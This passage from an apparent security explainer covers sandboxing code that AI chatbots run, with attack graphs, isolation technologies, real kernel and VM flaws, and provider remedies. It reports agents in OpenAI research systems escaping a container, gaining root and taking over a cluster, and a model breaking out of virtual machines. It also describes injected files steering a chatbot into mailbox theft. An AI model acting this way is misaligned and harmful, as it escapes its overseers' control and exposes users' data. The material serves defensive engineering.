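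| Display | The conversation | A preview can't communicate | An offline frame whose messages the main page ignores | Show a preview that tries to contact a test server and the main page |

A tester should replace the model with a script that always does what the attacker wants. A real model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so one refusal would prove little. The script gives the same result each time and tests only the restrictions around the model.

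The provider also has to keep repeating the tests. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. It recommends having AI agents continuously try to break the most important restrictions.

The mailbox limit is especially useful here. Before opening the price list, the chatbot fetches only the messages the buyer exchanged with this supplier. If the malicious file came from the supplier, the supplier can steal only messages it already has. If someone else tampered with the file, they learn some prices but don't get the rest of the mailbox.

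The limit becomes awkward when the buyer asks how a rival supplier's offer compares, because the chatbot then has to ask for approval or start again in a new conversation that contains only the checked figures from the price list.

None of these controls guarantees a correct answer. A dishonest supplier can put false prices in the list, and no sandbox can detect that.

### How weaknesses combine

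An attack graph maps the same system from the attacker's side. Each point on it is something the attacker has, such as control of the container, and each arrow is a failure that turns it into something more. The buyer's chatbot gives a small graph:

| The attacker has | The attacker gains | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious price list | Code running in the container | File parsing |
| Code running in the container | Unrelated email in the conversation | The check on email searches |
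| Unrelated email in the conversation | A copy of that email | Any one of the resolver, package server, proxy or display controls |
| Code running in the container | Control of the host | Container isolation, or the login on a host service |
| Control of the host | Another way to send data out | The host's outbound filter |

Some invented figures show why the shape of the graph matters. Suppose the attacker already has code in the container, stays off the host, and faces controls that each fail independently one time in ten. The chance that at least one of the four exits is open is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Stealing unrelated email also requires the check on email searches to fail, so the chance of that theft is 0.1 × 34%, or 3.4%.

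Halving the failure rate of the email check lowers the risk to unrelated email to 1.7%, because every route to that email passes through the check. The same improvement to one exit lowers the risk only to 3.1%. A provider with time to improve one thing should therefore improve the email check.

The arithmetic looks much better when an attacker has to defeat every control. Four independent controls that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in 10,000. Now add a 2% chance of a shared fault that defeats all four at once:

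0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201

The total, again illustrative, is about 2%, roughly 200 times higher. Improving each control until it fails only one time in 100 would barely change that total, because almost all the risk comes from the shared fault.

Attackers look for the weakest control and can reuse any method that gets past it, so real failures aren't random in this way. The figures are therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting break-ins.

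Shared faults are easy to create by accident. If the network filter, the process monitor and the logs all run on the host, an attacker with root there can switch all of them off. In OpenAI's research systems, one failure led to others on 19 July 2026. Agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape the container of the package server, an internal store of software libraries, and gain root on the machine underneath. In a separate run that day, other agents regained administrator access to the package server and went on to take over a Kubernetes cluster. They used credentials they found along the way to create load balancers (services that distribute incoming traffic), which gave them control of part of the network's edge and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

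OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls. A provider can test for independence by checking whether any two controls share a host, a credential or a configuration file. For example, if the container's firewall and the host's firewall take their rules from the same file, one bad edit can open both.

### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly

Providers have four main ways to separate code from the host: ordinary containers, gVisor, microVMs (small virtual machines such as Firecracker's) and WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside another program and can use only one block of memory and the functions the outer program provides.

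Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that use the first three methods. They checked whether code could read 28 details about the host, such as its processor model. It could read ten from the ordinary container, two from gVisor and none from Firecracker. They assumed an operator running untrusted code on its own machines, so they didn't test whether one customer could attack another.

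| | What hostile code can attack | Main cost | Recent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | Little extra | Copy Fail; three breakouts in November 2025 |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then a small part of the host's | Slower kernel requests; some programs don't work | Two leaks of information about the host, but no published escape in two years |
| Firecracker | Its own guest kernel, then a small program on the host | Start-up time and memory for another kernel | Two flaws in 2026 that could affect the host |
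| WebAssembly | The program that runs it and the functions connected to it | Software needs a special build | Two critical flaws in Wasmtime; Terrarium |

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026, shows the danger of a shared kernel. Linux keeps recently read files in memory to avoid fetching them from disk again. Im (2026), whose team found the flaw, explains in *Copy Fail* that containers built on the same base software can share these copies. A container that changes a shared file normally gets a private version, but Copy Fail let a program without root privileges change the shared copy itself.

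Code in one container could alter a library that a neighbouring container was about to load, or a program that the host would later run as root. The file on disk stayed the same, so disk scanners found nothing. This broke the assumption that a container can't change a file it has permission only to read.

Updating the host's kernel fixes Copy Fail. Im lists gVisor and microVMs as effective protection too, because code inside them doesn't share the host's cached files. Srnka (2026) reported in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that E2B's Firecracker microVMs were safe. Providers could also block the part of the kernel's cryptography interface that contained the flaw, but Docker's first attempt to do this by default broke 32-bit programs.

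The flaw had been in Linux since 2017. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned of a working exploit in circulation two days after the disclosure, which left operators little time to patch. A provider that uses ordinary containers repeatedly has to patch kernel flaws before attackers exploit them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over two years, compared with 11 across all the isolation engines they studied. Many of the kernel flaws have nothing to do with containers, but an ordinary container puts much more of the kernel within an attacker's reach.

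The November 2025 breakout vulnerabilities were in runc, the program that starts most Linux containers. To exploit them, an attacker needs to start a container with custom settings, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025). They are less worrying for a chatbot because its users normally can't choose those settings.

gVisor reduces the exposure by handling most requests itself. Its filter allows 84 kinds of request to the host's kernel, against 361 in Docker's default filter. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that it slows programs that make many kernel requests, and *Sandlock* (2026) adds that some software-building tools run into compatibility problems. Neither cost should matter much for a sales spreadsheet.

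Firecracker's filter allows only 55 kinds of request. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts its start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. That delay matters less for a chatbot, whose user is already waiting for the model, than for a tiny program that runs thousands of times an hour. AWS uses Firecracker for its Lambda service, and several companies that rent out sandboxes for AI agents also use it, according to *SideKernel* (2026).

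The virtual machine boundary has had flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one that might let an attacker with root in the virtual machine run code on the host. It was in an optional feature, could be exploited only under further conditions, and affected no AWS service. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer, a companion program meant to contain anyone who gets out of the virtual machine. That flaw could let someone overwrite files on the host.

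Other virtual machines can be much weaker. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a security engineer asked an AI model, GPT 5.6-Cyber, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The engineer counted three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before it finished. The engineer updated the software after each escape, and the model found several previously unknown flaws for the last one. Against Firecracker, the model crashed the host but did not escape. This was one engineer's test on one computer with some of the processor's protections turned off, so it can't establish that Firecracker will prevent escapes. It does show that "runs in a virtual machine" is too vague for a customer to rely on.

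The helper programs that support a virtual machine can also fail. Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) records an escape from Kata through a file-sharing helper and settings that were on by default.

The strongest security claims are about WebAssembly. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for financial agents, says it will provide "bulletproof isolation". But in April 2026, the developers of Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly, published 12 security advisories in one day, including two for critical flaws that could let code out of the sandbox. They had found 11 of the 12 flaws with AI tools in three weeks. Neither critical flaw affected the configuration most used in production, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026).

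Terrarium, a code sandbox from the AI company Cohere, had a security flaw in the JavaScript program that surrounded its WebAssembly environment. The sandbox ran Python in WebAssembly and gave the Python code a stand-in for an object that a browser would normally provide. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that this stand-in inherited links to the rest of the JavaScript program. Code could follow those links out of the sandbox and run commands as root in the surrounding container.

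The designers assumed that the object exposed only what they had put in it. Creating it without inherited links closes this path. An attacker could read secrets from the program's settings and connect to databases on the container's network, though running the surrounding program under an ordinary account would have reduced the damage. Cohere fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1 and then retired Terrarium, so its remaining users should move to something else.

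A chatbot that needs ordinary Python libraries should probably run each conversation in gVisor or a microVM. WebAssembly suits small calculations and can run inside a microVM as an extra layer. Providers have to keep whichever software they choose current. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of E2B had gone 399 days without changing its default version of Firecracker.

### Controls around the container

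None of these kinds of isolation protects the model or the services that the container may use, so those need controls of their own.

Replacing sandboxes often limits how long an attacker can keep a foothold. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session and suggests keeping a pool of clean ones ready so users don't have to wait. Idle sandboxes cost money, which gives providers a reason to reuse them between customers. Providers shouldn't, because anything the last customer's code left behind would then run next to the new customer's files.

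Saved files can outlast the container. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction in an agent's saved memory or workspace is loaded again each time the agent starts. A provider should treat a restored workspace like a stranger's upload, and scan and parse it the same way.

Services and credentials should be just as narrowly scoped. A package cache should serve one account, and a credential should cover one task and expire soon afterwards. The SANS Internet Storm Center also advises using short-lived credentials with few rights. An attacker with a live connection can still use a credential immediately, so it needs narrow permissions even if it expires quickly.

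Default-deny egress blocks every outbound connection except the few the product needs, and it has to cover DNS lookups and shared services too. A provider can also enforce the rules outside the host, so that they still apply if an attacker takes over the host.

*Tracekit Box* proposes having a separate program record each tool call and sign the record, to keep logs out of an attacker's reach. Even an accurate log may show nothing unusual, though. Anthropic points out that when a malicious tool result steers an agent into theft, the log shows a successful, authorised request.

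Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

The provider can also check the output before the model reads it. Anthropic passes tool results through software that can inspect them, and suggests using a small, fast model to do this. The inspection adds a delay and will miss some attacks. A stricter method works for narrow tasks. For the buyer's comparison, the orchestrator could accept only a table of known product codes and prices, and discard everything else. Hostile code could still return a false price, but it couldn't add an instruction such as "now search the mailbox". This method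 is too restrictive for open-ended work such as summarising a contract.

### What providers have announced

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the most detailed remedies. On 20 July, the company required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM and initially blocked all their outbound traffic. Its longer-term design keeps virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code and adds two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. High-risk code can't reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached pages for specific work.

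OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the shared services that such code can still contact. It is adding host sensors that detect attempts to gain extra privileges, and decoys that raise an alarm when accessed. OpenAI is still developing tools that use its own models to test these restrictions automatically.

The two network layers are the most valuable part of the design because they directly address shared faults. An attacker who gains root on a host could disable the sandbox's filter but would still have to get past the cluster's filter. The design will work only if the two layers take their rules from different places. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits.

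These remedies apply to OpenAI's research systems. They show ChatGPT customers how OpenAI now thinks about hostile code, but the report doesn't present them as changes to ChatGPT's containers. Advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought the report also left open which standards and controls the wider industry should adopt.

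Anthropic runs code from ordinary Claude chats in gVisor, on separate infrastructure, and keeps their files for one session. For Cowork, it describes six isolation mechanisms around the virtual machine. It enforces two of them from outside the machine's kernel, so those two should keep working even if an attacker gains root inside it. It keeps the other four simple. Few providers explain as clearly which controls they expect an attacker with root to defeat.

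Microsoft's most recent announcement, *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), introduced an early preview of tools for confining agents on Windows, which is a separate product from Copilot's hosted sandbox. The hosted sandbox still relies on the Hyper-V boundary that Microsoft describes for Azure's dynamic sessions. AWS similarly gives each code-interpreter session its own Firecracker virtual machine.

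These descriptions cover separation from the host in much more detail than they cover what happens to output. A company choosing a chatbot should also ask which shared services the container can reach, and whether the chatbot can still search email after opening a stranger's file in the same conversation.

### Should a provider fix root inside the container?

Microsoft fixed the flaw that gave Bernard root access in Copilot's container but paid no bounty for it. There are good arguments both for and against fixing such a flaw.

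There is a case for not defending the ordinary account inside the container, since it was never meant to separate one customer from another. The provider invites users to run any code they like there and soon throws the container away. Two of the microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested run code as root by default. This can be a sound choice because root lets users install system software, and engineers who know that the code has root are less tempted to rely on restrictions inside the sandbox. Copy Fail also worked without root. Engineers might do more good by patching hosts than by defending the ordinary account.

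Those who want a fix can point to flaws that do require root, such as the Firecracker flaw in AWS's April bulletin. Keeping an attacker out of root would have blocked that route to the host. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a related benefit in a test of Copy Fail against rootless containers, where even root inside the container has only an ordinary account's rights on the host. The kernel blocked the attempt to gain more rights. That doesn't necessarily protect neighbouring containers, because changing the shared files took no special rights.

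Root also gives an attacker control over anything the provider leaves inside the sandbox. Anthropic's proxy for Cowork, for example, runs inside the virtual machine, where an attacker with root could presumably interfere with it. Flaws that give an attacker root are often easy to fix. Stricter file permissions would have closed both of the ones that researchers found in Copilot's container.

Whether a flaw that gives root inside the container is a security flaw depends on what the ordinary account protects. If the program that reports results, the network proxy or the monitoring runs inside the container, it is a security flaw and deserves a prompt fix. If all of those run outside, root gives an attacker much less, though it may still help them reach a flaw like the one in Firecracker. The provider can check by running the tests in its threat model from the ordinary account and again as root.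 Any control that fails only as root should move outside the container, and until it does, the provider should treat a new way to gain root as urgent.
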